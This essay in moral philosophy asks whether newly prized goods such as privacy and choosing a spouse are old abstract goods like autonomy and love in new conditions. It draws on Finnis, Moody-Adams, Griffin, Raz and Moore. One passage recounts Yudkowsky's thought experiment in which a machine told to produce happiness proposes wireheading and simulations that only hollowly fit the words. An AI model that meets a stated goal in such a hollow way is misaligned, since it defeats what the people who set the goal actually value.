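# Whether newly recognized goods are applications of abstract old goods

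## Lists of intrinsic goods and the charge that they leave goods out

An intrinsic good is something good for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. Pleasure, friendship and knowledge are common examples. Moral philosophers since Plato have tried to say what else is intrinsically good, often by giving a list. Critics object that such lists are never finished, since older ones leave out privacy and the free choice of a spouse, which became widely valued only recently. One reply is that these are old goods, such as autonomy or love, in modern circumstances, and that a short list in general terms covered them all along. A rival view is that some recent goods are valuable in a way the old terms don't describe. Writers on artificial intelligence also worry that even a list that covers everything may be too imprecise to give to a powerful machine as its goal.

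The usual way to find an intrinsic good is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. This is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the person answering has to say "it just is". What they are then describing is an intrinsic good, and the goodness of everything earlier in the chain derives from it. Money, medicine and sleep come earlier in the chain, and Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives them as examples of things that are good merely as means, though people who enjoy sleeping might dispute that example.

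A thing can also be good for somebody without being good, full stop. A villain's health is good for him, but one can doubt that it is a good thing he has it. Most of the recent debate concerns well-being, meaning what is good for the person living the life. According to the objective list theory, several distinct things make a life go well, whether or not the person wants them. Its main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure counts, and the desire theory, on which people do better as more of their desires come true.

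The charge of leaving goods out is a bigger problem for some of these views than for others. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) develops a distinction between enumerative theories, which state which things are good for us, and explanatory theories, which state why anything is good for us. (Fletcher compares the Ten Commandments, which enumerate wrong acts, with the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them.) Hedonism and objective list theories are enumerative. The desire theory is explanatory, and on this theory the particular things that are good for us depend on what we want. New goods are therefore little problem for a desire theorist. If people start to want privacy, privacy becomes good for them. But the theory counts too many things as good, including a saucer of mud in Hooker's example of a person who wants one for its own sake.

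### Five published lists

The theory's defenders have mostly settled on short lists. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives five goods as examples and argues that theorists can identify a "fairly-determinate list". Fletcher proposes six, as does Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, and Hooker has five. The longest list here is half a century old: William Frankena, in *Ethics*, collected eighteen entries that philosophers had put forward as good in themselves. (The legal philosopher John Finnis has another well-known list, of seven basic goods.)

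| Author | Goods on the list |
|---|---|
| Rice | loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Hooker | pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy |
| Reichlin | health, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, friendship and other affective relationships, autonomy or freedom |
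| Frankena (shortened) | life, consciousness and activity; health; pleasure; happiness; truth; knowledge and wisdom; beauty; aesthetic experience; virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; just distribution; harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty; reputation |

None of the five lists names privacy or the choice of a partner. Rice, Hooker and Reichlin each have a term for autonomy and one for close relationships, and Frankena has freedom and love, so a defender of any of these four lists could try to fit the missing goods under those headings. This is harder with Fletcher's list, which includes friendship but not autonomy, freedom or love. Fletcher says he lacked the space to test those three. A reader who wanted to fit the choice of a partner under his headings would have to rely on friendship, happiness and self-respect.

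Frankena presented the entries in his table as candidates, noted that they overlap, and wrote that "others could be added". He left autonomy off because he thought it belongs to the form of a good life, meaning the attitude in which a person lives it, rather than to the activities and experiences that make it up.

### The omission objection and the application reply

A list of intrinsic goods fails if it omits even one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, if someone holds that well-being consists only in friendship and pleasure, a critic need only show that knowledge also makes people better off. The omission objection generalizes this, charging that any finite list of intrinsic goods leaves some out. Its two usual examples are privacy and romantic choice. People now treat being unobserved and marrying someone they chose as worth having for their own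 sake. The objector says that for most of history few people prized either, and nobody who listed goods then would have thought to include them. If the old lists omitted these two, today's lists presumably omit whatever people will come to prize next.

That last step is an induction from two cases, and it is only as strong as the claim that both goods really were missing. A list that doesn't name a good may still include it under a broader one.

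According to the application reply, newly recognized goods are abstract old goods realized in new conditions, so the list need not grow. An abstract good, such as autonomy or friendship, has a general name and can be realized in many ways. A specific good, such as marriage between partners who chose each other, belongs to a particular practice or form of life. On this view, specific goods change over time while abstract goods stay the same.

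Philosophers who write lists often treat a proposed good as already covered by other entries. Frankena left out communion with God, which Augustine and Aquinas thought the highest good, partly because it would presumably come under knowledge and mutual love. Fletcher leaves out knowledge and sketches a reason. When knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit may really come from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, in which case a separate entry would count the same benefit twice. Hooker suggests that appreciating beauty is a kind of important knowledge, provided that beauty is objective.

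The encyclopedia's article on intrinsic value mentions untouched wilderness as a conspicuous gap in Frankena's list, and suggests that he might again say that an existing entry covers it. This reply is weaker than some of the others and would be hard for him to defend, because he held that what is good in itself is the experience of the things on his list, and many people value wilderness even where nobody goes.

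Hooker has an argument that shows when a good cannot be reduced to one already on the list. Keeping up a friendship with a difficult person for decades is an achievement, so perhaps friendship is only a kind of achievement. Hooker assumes that each good benefits a life less the more of it the life already contains. If friendship were just another achievement, a person with a great many achievements and no friends would gain little from making one friend. The gain is very large, so friendship needs its own entry. The argument is good, but it may prove less than Hooker wants. Someone who has eaten well all his life and then hears music for the first time also gains a great deal, though both experiences are pleasures. A large gain could mean only that the person has met an unfamiliar kind of an old good.

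The tests for adding a good to a list have the same problem. Fletcher imagines two people with identical bundles of the listed goods, then gives one of them something extra. If that person now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list, unless a listed good already explains the difference or we have mistaken the thing's usefulness for intrinsic value. Reichlin, who allows that new circumstances may add items to his list, asks whether most people desire the thing, whether those who get it are glad of it, whether the satisfaction lasts, whether people can come to see a benefit they had overlooked, and whether they miss it badly when they lose it. Privacy might well meet all five criteria, but so would anything that was simply autonomy under another name, so meeting them doesn't show that a good is new.

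### Four ways a new good can relate to an old one

Putting privacy "under" autonomy can mean different things. A newly valued good may be an instance of a listed good, a more specific kind of it, a mixture of several listed goods, or a means to one. Only a mixture can leave the list incomplete.

When two neighbours become friends, their friendship is new, but nobody thinks a list of goods that already includes friendship needs a new entry for it. Reichlin describes the entries on his list as types of good in this sense. Any event that is an instance of a type benefits the person concerned, and new instances leave the types unchanged.

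A more determinate kind is related to its general kind as scarlet is to red. Scarlet is one way of being red, not red plus a separate ingredient, and nothing is red without being some particular shade. Loving a sister is likewise one way of loving. It differs from loving a husband or a friend, but it is entirely love, so a list that includes love already includes it. The list leaves open whether one kind of love is worth more than another.

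A dinner that a family cooks together combines pleasure, company and, if the cooking goes well, some achievement. If the dinner is worth exactly what those parts are worth, a list of intrinsic goods that includes them covers it. But most people would not trade it for the same food eaten alone, the same conversation by telephone and an hour of successful baking on another day, even though these would supply much the same parts. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, wrote of mixed goods, whose value lies in the particular way they combine other goods. If the listed goods do not explain everything that is good about the dinner, the list is incomplete.

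Lists of ultimate goods deliberately exclude means, so a list that lacks a newly recognized means is not incomplete. Medicine, for example, is a means to health. A fair test of whether something is only a means is whether people would miss it if they could get its result another way. People who could stay healthy without medicine would not miss it. If privacy were only a protection against burglars and gossips, people in a town with neither should not mind losing it.

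### Two senses of "complete"

A list of intrinsic goods can be complete as an inventory, meaning that it names every ultimate good, or complete as a guide, meaning that it is enough for someone who must act on it. Neither guarantees the other. A man planning a weekend for his elderly aunt may do very well with pleasure, company and rest, though these are far from a full inventory. Frankena reviewed his list of eighteen entries, set aside those that concern the overall pattern of a life, and concluded that two things make the rest good: pleasure or satisfaction, and some kind of excellence. If he is right, those two come close to a full inventory, but they would give the man planning the weekend very little help.

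Most short lists of intrinsic goods resemble inventories. Fletcher openly takes no position on how his six goods compare in importance, or on whether a good life needs some minimum of any of them, and he leaves the nature of friendship, virtue and the rest to further inquiry. He replies that other theories have similar gaps, since a hedonist must explain what pleasure is and a desire theorist must explain what desire is. That is a fair defence of the list as a theory of well-being, but it doesn't do much to help someone make a decision.

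Autonomy is a good example of the difficulty. Hooker asks whether it is enough that people act on desires they want to have, or on their own value judgements, and whether those judgements must themselves be autonomous in origin, or at least sensible. He finds these questions too difficult for his essay, so he assumes that a life contains autonomy to the extent that the person has a variety of important options and her choices reflect value judgements she has considered at least once. A woman might gladly accept the one husband her parents propose, and want to be the sort of daughter who accepts. She is autonomous if autonomy means acting on desires one wants to have, but this is doubtful on Hooker's account because she had so few options. Two advisers who both list autonomy as a good could therefore give her parents opposite advice.

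Even if every newly recognized good is an application of an abstract good already on a list, the list could still be a poor guide. How poor depends on who is using it. Human readers fill in the details from what they already know about love or marriage, but the worry about artificial intelligence is that AI systems may not.

An optimizer is an agent or system that searches many options for the one that scores highest on a stated objective. For example, a shopper who compares every phone contract on the market by price alone is an optimizer.

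A hollow reading of a good fits the words for that good but lacks what made it worth having. For example, buying ten thousand followers is a hollow reading of "having more friends".

In *Complexity of value*, a wiki article last updated in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine that will then bring it about. The machine first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human being in a perfect simulation. Yudkowsky calls this thought experiment "a very bad example" that may still give the right intuition. It starts from a single phrase, whereas Frankena's list, which Yudkowsky quotes in the same article, would rule out at least the simulation, since a person whose companions are all simulated has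 no mutual affection and is wrong about nearly everything around them. A longer list therefore excludes some hollow readings that a shorter one allows. But each added word also needs explaining. In Yudkowsky's story, once he has told the machine that relationships must be real, it asks him what makes a relationship good.

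## The case that new goods are applications of old ones

John Finnis (1980), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, suggests that his seven basic goods, most of them broad categories, are all the basic purposes of human action.

| Basic good | What Finnis puts under it |
|---|---|
| Life | survival, health, freedom from the pain of illness and injury, perhaps having children |
| Knowledge | knowing things for their own sake, from mathematics to gossip |
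| Play | any performance with no point beyond itself |
| Aesthetic experience | enjoying beauty in art or nature, whether one makes it or only takes it in |
| Sociability (friendship) | everything from minimal peace between people to full friendship |
| Practical reasonableness | thinking for oneself about how to live and acting on it, which includes freedom and integrity |
| Religion | a concern with whatever order lies behind the world, which Finnis finds even in some atheists |

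Finnis thinks that the countless other things people pursue will prove on analysis to be "ways or combinations of ways of pursuing" the seven goods on his list. His best example is the family. Anthropologists often treat sex, mating and child-rearing as one topic, but Finnis separates them by asking what a person is pursuing. Sex may be play, an expression of love, an attempt to have a child, or several of these at once. A couple who want a child simply for the sake of having one are pursuing the good of life, which they pass on. When they cherish and teach the child, they are also pursuing friendship and knowledge, so on this analysis the family does not need to be added to the list.

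Finnis also has reasons for keeping things off the list. He excludes bare urges, since having an urge doesn't make its object worthwhile. He excludes the conditions of a good, such as a sound brain, and the means to it, such as language, property and law. He treats courage and generosity as ways of pursuing goods. Much of what people have come to prize in the last few centuries fits this method easily. A paid holiday is a means to play, among other things. Climbing mountains, which few Europeans did for pleasure before the eighteenth century, is play, aesthetic experience and sometimes friendship.

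There is anthropological evidence on his side. The surveys he relies on report that every society values human life, restricts sexual activity, teaches its young something beyond practical matters, knows friendship and values play. Finnis adds that societies don't seem to share any principle as specific as a moral rule. The application reply predicts this pattern, in which everybody has the general goods and the particulars vary. His most useful witness is Edvard Westermarck, who was arguing for relativism. Westermarck concluded in 1932 that the important differences in moral opinion between peoples come from differences in factual knowledge, religious belief, reflection and living conditions. (He made an exception for disagreements over whom one has duties to.)

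These surveys are old and their findings are very general. Even if every society knows friendship, a Greek citizen and a modern teenager may get rather different things from it. But Finnis doesn't rest his argument on the surveys. He denies that one can infer what is good from what people everywhere value, and he uses the surveys only as reminders of what there is to choose from. He asks his readers whether each good "is a good, in itself, don't you think?" and has no proof for those who disagree.

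The weakest part of Finnis's claim is "combinations". Mayonnaise is made of egg yolk, oil and vinegar, but putting them side by side on a plate doesn't make mayonnaise. Similarly, Finnis could be right about the ingredients of a mixed good such as the family dinner without having a complete list of basic goods. To show that the list is complete, he would also have to show that combining goods never adds value of its own, and he doesn't argue for this. In a later postscript he added marriage to the basic goods, so he came to think that seven were too few.

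The seven headings are wide, but they don't quite accommodate everything. Finnis says that a demand for a plate of mud, for no reason at all, baffles us, and that cruelty needs explaining in a way that curiosity doesn't. (He suggests that some cruel people want freedom and authenticity but pursue them in a warped way.) If privacy or the choice of a spouse lay wholly outside the seven, people who had never prized them should find the wish for them as baffling as the wish for mud, and few do. This is some evidence that new goods are applications of old ones, but it comes from a biased sample, because a good with no connection to the old ones would have baffled everybody and had trouble becoming widely recognized.

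### Moody-Adams on why wholly new concepts could not spread

In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams uses a similar thought to argue for the reply, though she writes about moral concepts rather than goods. Her argument can be set out in five steps, the third and fourth of which are implicit.

1. People make moral progress in their beliefs by deepening their grasp of moral concepts they already have. They make progress in their practices by putting the deeper understanding into effect in behaviour or institutions.
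2. Nobody could assimilate a moral insight, or spread it widely, if it required devising and applying totally new moral concepts.
3. Some moral insights have spread widely.
4. Those insights therefore didn't require totally new concepts.
5. So the moral failures of past societies weren't due to ignorance of new moral ideas. People refused to examine their own practices critically.

According to Senhorinho (2023), in *Educação e progresso moral*, Moody-Adams bases her idea of "deepening" a concept on the philosopher Mark Platts's notion of "semantic depth." People start with an austere grasp of a concept, enough to apply it in simple cases, and then meet situations it can't handle. A child may think fair shares are equal shares, and later see that a sick brother should have more of the blanket. She has the same concept of fairness but understands it better. Moody-Adams thinks no single conception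 ever captures the whole of a moral concept, and that there will be no final truth about such a concept until the last human being has had and shared their experience.

This gives the application reply a good answer to the complaint that nobody centuries ago would have listed today's goods, because people then had the concepts but only a shallow understanding of them. The drawback is that even a list of every such concept could never be a complete guide.

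The argument depends on the second step, and there on the word "totally". Suppose a reformer used a word that she couldn't connect with anything her hearers already cared about. They would have no reason to take it up, and Moody-Adams is surely right about this case. Very few new concepts are like that, however. From 1969 onwards, women in the United States met in small groups to compare their experiences, and discovered that many of them had been through the same things at work. By the mid-1970s there was a name for one of these things, sexual harassment. People could learn the term quickly because others could explain it in old words such as "boss", "threat" and "unwanted". Moody-Adams can describe this as a deeper grasp of injustice. Somebody else can describe it as a new concept that old words are enough to introduce. Its rapid spread fits both descriptions, so it can't decide between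 them. (Matthew Congdon, who has criticized her argument, covers sexual harassment in his book *Moral Articulation*, along with genocide, racism and hate speech, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* reports.)

Explaining a new good in familiar terms may not show that it is an application of an old one. Similarly, an adult can teach a child chess using only words the child already knows, like "board", "move" and "take", but it doesn't follow that chess is an application of some game the child could already play.

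Children also pose a problem for the second step. All adults once had no moral concepts and acquired their first ones from examples, correction and practice, so people can learn moral concepts that are new to them. Moody-Adams could answer that children learn from people who already have the concept, whereas a reformer has to persuade a society in which nobody else has it. This difference makes uptake slower and less likely, but I doubt that it makes uptake impossible, since a reformer can also teach by example.

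Even if Moody-Adams is right about concepts, a conclusion about goods needs a further step. Listeners in 1800 had the concept of music, which covers jazz, but it doesn't follow that everything good about jazz was already available to someone who loved Haydn. Her argument does support the weaker claim that a new good can spread only if it has enough in common with familiar goods for people to begin to appreciate it, even if it doesn't have everything in common with them.

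The fifth step, about refusal, fits slaveholders who prized their own liberty and declined to think about other people's, a failing for which Samuel Johnson taunted American colonists in 1775. It fits badly where circumstances kept a good out of reach. A family of eight who slept in one room went without privacy for lack of space, not because they refused to examine their attitude to it. The application reply's own explanation, that old goods take new forms in new conditions, is more charitable to people in the past than Moody-Adams's, and more plausible for goods of this kind.

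Julia Hermann, a philosopher at the University of Twente, objects to Moody-Adams's view that people typically gain an insight first and then change their institutions. In *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, Hermann argues that people work out what justice means by drafting laws, trying out policies and living through injustice, so that beliefs and practices change each other. (Moody-Adams allows that the order can be reversed.) In the 2019 article *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann goes further and treats changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions as the main driver of progress.

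Her criticism supports the application reply in one respect, because it makes changed conditions central. But it also creates a difficulty, because if later laws and experiments supply much of what "justice" means, the old concept contained less of the new understanding than the word "deepening" suggests.

### How an abstract good yields a specific one

Defenders of the reply need an account of how a general good, such as friendship, becomes a particular one. Martha Nussbaum's *Non-Relative Virtues* (1988) offers one for the virtues. She begins with a sphere of experience that belongs to almost any human life and in which everyone has to act somehow, such as the fear of death, bodily appetite or the sharing of scarce resources. She then defines the virtue as whatever it is to act and respond well in that sphere. Courage, for example, is whatever it is to deal well with the fear of serious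 harm. She deliberately leaves the content of the virtue open, for people to fill in through experience and argument.

She compares this to thunder. People who hear a noise in the clouds can all call it "thunder" and still disagree about what it is. They are disagreeing about the same thing because the noise fixes what the word refers to. In the same way, two societies with very different ideas of courage are giving rival answers to the same question, and one answer may be better.

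*Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* applies Nussbaum's approach to friendship, criticizing Aristotle's account and offering an alternative based on contemporary understandings. Aristotle thought that the best friendships hold between good men who are alike in virtue, and he classed the friendship of husband and wife among those between unequals. A modern couple who regard each other as equals disagree with him, but on Nussbaum's approach they and Aristotle are still talking about the same thing.

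The approach secures continuity by fixing the question in advance. The answer may still contain something new, so somebody who believes in distinct new goods could accept all of it. The spheres themselves may also change. Nussbaum considers the objection that generosity, as Aristotle describes it, presupposes private property, so a society without property would have no place for it. A more recent example is how to treat strangers one meets only online. This could be a new sphere or part of the old one of living with other people, and whether the corresponding virtue is new depends largely on which description one picks.

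James Griffin's derivation of human rights, in *On Human Rights* (2008), has a tighter structure. Griffin starts from the human capacity to choose a conception of a worthwhile life and pursue it. A person who has this must choose for herself, which is autonomy. She needs enough education and resources for the choice to be real, which is minimum provision. Other people must also not forcibly stop her from pursuing what she has chosen, which is liberty. More specific rights follow when one adds facts about human nature and society. For freedom of the press, the derivation runs roughly like this:

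1. People need to be able to find out and discuss what bears on how they live.
2. In a large society with printing, they do much of this through newspapers and books.
3. A government that controls the press can therefore control what they find out and discuss.
4. So, in such a society, people have a right to a free press.

Only the first premise states a value, and that value is old. The second states a fact that became true at a certain time. People in a village where all news travels by word of mouth do not need a free press, so they have not overlooked anything by not valuing one. This argument is probably the best model for the application reply, because a critic can check each line and identify any that is false.

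A free press is a protection, valuable mainly as a means, so a list of intrinsic goods can leave it out. If a newly recognized good is valuable for its own sake, showing that it also protects autonomy explains only part of its value.

Griffin objects to torture largely because it destroys the victim's ability to decide something and stick to the decision. Torture often does this, but a victim whose will survives has still suffered something terrible, and the obvious reason is that it hurt. Griffin can reply that he is explaining which evils violate human rights, and that pain is bad for other reasons. A defender of a short list of goods cannot give this reply, and must either place the missing value under a good already on the list or add a new one. It is also unclear whether autonomy, Griffin's starting point, is an old good.

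Henry Richardson's *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) describes a third relation, specification. A specification of a general norm is a narrower norm that adds clauses about who, when, where, how and so on. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the general one, and the added clauses must be relevant to the general one. For example, "adults should be able to choose whom they marry" is a specification of "people should be able to choose how they live". "Adults should be able to choose whom they marry if the bride's father receives two cows" is not, because the cows have nothing to do with choosing how to live. Richardson's later work applies the same idea to ends, so it carries over to goods fairly easily.

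Too many norms count as specifications of the same abstract good. "Adults should be able to refuse a spouse whom their parents propose" is also a way of letting people choose how they live, and it is a much weaker norm. Richardson would have us choose the specification that makes our commitments as a whole most coherent. This helps, but the weaker norm might well be the more coherent one in a society whose other norms stress obedience to parents. In *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018), Richardson argues that a moral community can establish new norms by settling questions that its older norms left open. On that view, the specific norm is new and still faithful to the general one. The list of abstract goods doesn't grow, but it would be odd to say that it contained the specific norm all along.

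### What the reply gains

The most obvious attraction of this view is that it keeps the list of basic goods short. If hiking, jazz and online friendship each needed an entry, the list would grow without limit and would no longer explain much. It would also count the same benefit more than once whenever a new good overlapped with old ones. But a short list is better only if it explains everything the long one does, which is disputed.

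The reply also supplies a standard for criticizing earlier societies. Consider a girl in 1400 whose father marries her to a man she dislikes. If choosing a spouse only became good once people prized it, she lost nothing by not choosing. According to the application reply, she lost love and freedom, both of which her father valued. A believer in distinct new goods can also criticize the father, by saying that the girl missed a good that nobody yet knew about. But the father could have followed the criticism based on love and freedom, because he would have hated somebody else to arrange his life, and his neighbours could have pointed this out. Religious conservatives also find it attractive that the reply appeals to values people already held. *The Idea of Moral Progress*, a First Things essay with the same title as Moody-Adams's article, takes up the claim that gains such as religious toleration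 are a "development or unfolding of received moral wisdom".

The view also explains why newcomers usually grasp a new good without much trouble. Finnis holds that a person's own understanding of the basic goods enables her, when she studies history or anthropology, to see the point of ways of life she would never choose. Somebody who has never watched birds can understand the appeal in an afternoon, because she already knows what it is to be curious and to enjoy looking at beautiful things. The explanation works less well for goods that take years to appreciate. A person who knows all about play and competition may watch several days of a cricket match and still not see why anyone loves it. She may lack only information about the game, or there may be something good in it that play and competition don't describe. The ease with which people learn other goods doesn't show which is true.

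Some philosophers think this approach is overconfident. Thomas Nagel called the idea that we know the basic principles of morality, and have trouble only with interpreting and applying them, "one of the most fantastic conceits to which our conceited species has been drawn". The philosopher Godlovitch put the passage at the front of a paper on moral progress. It is a remark rather than an argument, and it concerns principles rather than goods, but it is still a fair warning to anyone who claims to have a complete list, as Finnis does with his seven purposes, though he also says there is "no magic in the number seven".

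### Is the list itself arbitrary?

Fitting a new good under an old heading achieves very little if nothing explains why some goods are on the list and others are not. In a 2009 book, Ben Bradley asks what principle, if any, determines which goods belong. Objective list theorists sometimes answer that explanation has to stop somewhere. Reichlin tries to improve on that answer with two replies to Bradley.

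His first reply is that the published lists agree more than critics suggest. He says friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them, and autonomy and aesthetic experience on nearly all, sometimes under other names. This overstates the agreement, since Fletcher's list doesn't include knowledge and Finnis's seven goods don't include achievement. Overlap would be modest evidence anyway, because the people who write these lists have mostly read each other.

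The second reply is that a good belongs on the list if it is desirable, that is, if it meets Reichlin's five conditions, which include being widely wanted and being badly missed. This test excludes revenge and power over others, though Frankena's list includes power. Reichlin argues that neither satisfies people for long. For the same reason, he doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, although Rice, Fletcher and Hooker all include it. These verdicts depend on psychological claims that he mostly takes from common experience, and some tyrants appear to have enjoyed their power for decades.

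Critics may say that the test turns the theory into one of its rivals. If we list friendship because it brings satisfaction, perhaps satisfaction is the real good, as hedonists say. Reichlin answers that friendship improves a life even while it brings worry and grief, and that people feel a void when it ends. If the test relies on what people want, perhaps the theory is a desire theory, on which the good is whatever well-informed people want. He answers that desires are evidence of what is good but don't make it good. This matters for new goods because a desire theory has no fixed list for them to fall under.

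Reichlin's answer is hard to reconcile with his first condition. He says the five conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient, so nothing is desirable unless most people want it most of the time. Suppose most people in 1300 did not want privacy. By this test, privacy was not a good for them and became one later when wants changed, which is what a desire theorist would say. Reichlin could count everybody who has ever lived, but then a good that people have prized only recently might fail the test even now. He could also treat widespread desire only as evidence that something is desirable, which seems to be his actual view. But then the condition would not be necessary, and his test would be less definite than he claims.

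The test doesn't settle how general the listed goods should be either. Reichlin applies it to types, such as friendship and autonomy, and defends having a list because he thinks judging each case separately would lead to mistakes. But "friendship", "friendship between equals" and "friendship with people one grew up with" could all pass. To explain why the first goes on the list and the others go under it, he would need an argument like Finnis's or Griffin's.

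Reichlin allows for additions to his list, so his defence is of limited use to someone who thinks the list need never grow. He gives a reason for including each of his six goods, but none to expect that there won't be a seventh.

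## The case that some new goods are distinct from the old ones

Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, argues that many goods have a beginning, whereas defenders of the application reply treat goods as permanent and only their circumstances as changing. His favourite example is opera, which began in Italy around 1600. Raz thinks the particular excellence of a good opera began with it. A Florentine in 1500 could enjoy songs, plays and dancing, but there was no operatic excellence for him to enjoy or miss.

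Raz writes about values rather than goods, and he states his view in two theses:

- The special social dependence thesis: some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them.
- The general social dependence thesis: with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either because the special thesis applies to them or because they depend on values to which it applies.

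For Raz, a practice sustains a value if people behave roughly as they would if they knew about the value, and do so because they openly believe that this behaviour is worthwhile. They may be wrong about why it is worthwhile. Villagers who sing together every Sunday because they think it keeps illness away can still be sustaining the value of singing together. A good may therefore be much older than anyone's understanding of it, and a philosopher's list of goods can omit one that people have enjoyed for centuries.

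His argument that new practices bring new values with them runs roughly as follows.

1. People created opera, by composing, staging and attending operas, during a period that historians can identify.
2. To understand what an opera is, one has to understand something about what makes an opera good, especially that the words and the music should enrich each other's meaning.
3. So the people who created the art form also created its standard of excellence.
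4. So that excellence did not exist before they did this.

Raz admits that the thought is "still obscure", though he finds it almost compelling. A critic could say that people in 1600 only gained access to something that was already there. Mountains were beautiful before anybody had the concepts to appreciate them, and perhaps the same is true of opera. Raz responds by asking whether the excellence of Jewish humour existed before the Jewish people, and whether Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that nobody had noticed. Most people will say no to the first question. But someone who thinks mathematicians discover their proofs might well say yes to the second, since the possible arrangements of four string parts don't depend on Haydn.

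Raz also holds that a value exists only if something could have it, and that nothing could be a good opera until people had some idea of opera. The argument depends on what "could" means. In 1500 there were singers, lutes and tragic stories, so in one sense a good opera was possible, though nobody had written one.

Even if the critic is right about all this, it does little to support the application reply, because a good can be distinct without being recent. Neptune is as old as Saturn, but astronomers still had to add it to their list of planets when they found it in 1846. Likewise, if operatic excellence existed before anyone discovered it, a list of goods that didn't cover it was incomplete all along. The application reply depends on whether operatic excellence is the same good as one already on the list.

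### What Raz exempts

Raz names four classes of value to which the special thesis doesn't apply. The first is purely sensual pleasure, such as the warmth of the sun on one's skin. The second is the beauty of natural things, which exists whether or not a culture has taught anyone to see it. The third consists of many "enabling" values, which are good because they make other goods possible. Freedom is his main example, since people can be free without anyone realizing it. The fourth is the value of people and of any other beings that can value things.

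The exemption for freedom is a large concession to the application reply. If freedom needs no practice to sustain it, it may have been a good in every century, and a newly prized freedom could easily be an old good in new conditions. But Raz adds that the point of freedom is to let people pursue other things, many of which have a history. Freedom would be of little use to a man alone on a bare island, because he would have very little to do.

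Raz thinks that all the goods that can give meaning to a life depend, directly or indirectly, on social practices. He says that being a teacher can make a life meaningful but being a non-murderer can't. His view suggests, roughly, that a new good is more likely to be an application of an old one the more it consists in freedom from interference, and less likely if it is a new kind of relationship, work or art. But many new goods will combine both, and Raz notes that on many views freedom is also part of what makes other goods valuable.

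### Specific goods as mixtures

People can pursue friendship only by being friends of a particular kind, such as old schoolfriends, colleagues who have lunch together or neighbours who confide in each other. Raz concludes that people reach general values only through specific ones. He also says that we explain general values by specific ones and specific values by general ones. We explain what is good about friendship by describing intimate friendships, work friendships and friendships based on common interests, and what is good about tragedies by pointing to the literary, dramatic and intellectual values they combine.

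Part of Raz's view fits the application reply. He allows that a society can respect a general value by sustaining specific ones, even if it has no concept of the general value. A country that upholds the rule of law respects freedom in this way. He also says that a general value can take forms that nobody yet knows. So he wouldn't be surprised if most new goods fell under some old heading, but he denies that the heading explains everything that is good about them.

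Raz's main example is the romantic comedy. A sceptic may say that neither romantic comedies nor psychological thrillers have a value of their own, because both are good if they are entertaining, insightful and beautiful to watch. Raz replies that we can't understand the value of everything as merely an instance of such general values. Romantic comedies are optimistic, well plotted and generous about people, but so are some domestic dramas. Romantic comedies may be distinct because of "the special way in which they combine these qualities". A missed train might be funny in a romantic comedy because the audience trusts that the couple will meet again, so the joke depends on the optimism. In a drama with just as much wit and hope, it might simply be sad.

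This shows that the two kinds of film are good in different ways, but perhaps not that they have different goods, since the difference may be only like that between two shades of red.

Raz has better evidence in the fact that standards can conflict. He points out that a feature that improves a Byzantine church might spoil a Gothic one. Conversely, large windows would improve a Gothic church but take up the wall that a Byzantine church needs for its mosaics. He finds the same pattern in systems of criminal justice. In an adversarial trial, where two sides compete before a neutral judge, a judge who took over the questioning would be doing his job badly, but in some other systems he is supposed to lead it. Raz concludes that we first decide what kind of thing something is and then judge how good it is of that kind. If he is right, no fixed value for light, or for active judges, could give the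 correct verdict in every case.

Raz also doubts that social forms differ mainly because conditions do. He remarks that people say this about the various forms of marriage but rarely test it, and he suspects it is often false. A local form may suit local conditions mainly because people have grown used to it, and another form might have done equally well. If so, nobody could derive the form from the abstract good and the conditions, as Griffin derives freedom of the press. But the form could still be an application of the good, just as an arch and a suspension bridge are both bridges even if an engineer could have used either to cross the same river.

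### Old ingredients and new wholes

A critic can grant that romantic comedies and operas are special mixtures but deny that they add any new goods to the list. On this view, a new mixture of old goods contains only old goods, just as the first martini contained only gin and vermouth, which already existed.

The best answer to this comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called wholes of this sort organic. His main example is a person enjoying something beautiful. He thought that a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and that mere awareness has little either, but that the awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable. He described the difference with a formula. If the parts are worth v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, then the whole is worth

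v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ + w,

where w is the value that belongs to the combination itself. It can be negative as well as positive.

Suppose, for illustration, that two songs each have words worth 2 and a tune worth 5. The words of each song suit its tune beautifully, and each song is worth 12, so w is 5. Now a singer swaps the words. The two texts and two tunes are the same, but each song is now worth perhaps 7, or less if the result is ridiculous. A complete list of the ingredients and their exact amounts would be the same before and after the swap, so it can't fully account for what was good about the songs.

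Some philosophers say instead that the parts themselves gain or lose value depending on what they are combined with. Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) distinguishes this view from Moore's. On this view, the words are worth more when sung to the right tune, and there is no separate w to add. A list of goods would still be inadequate without an account of how each good's value changes with its surroundings.

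Moore's principle refutes the claim that a list of goods and their amounts settles the value of everything made from them. It doesn't show that a new mixture is a new good, because two defenses of a short list are consistent with the principle.

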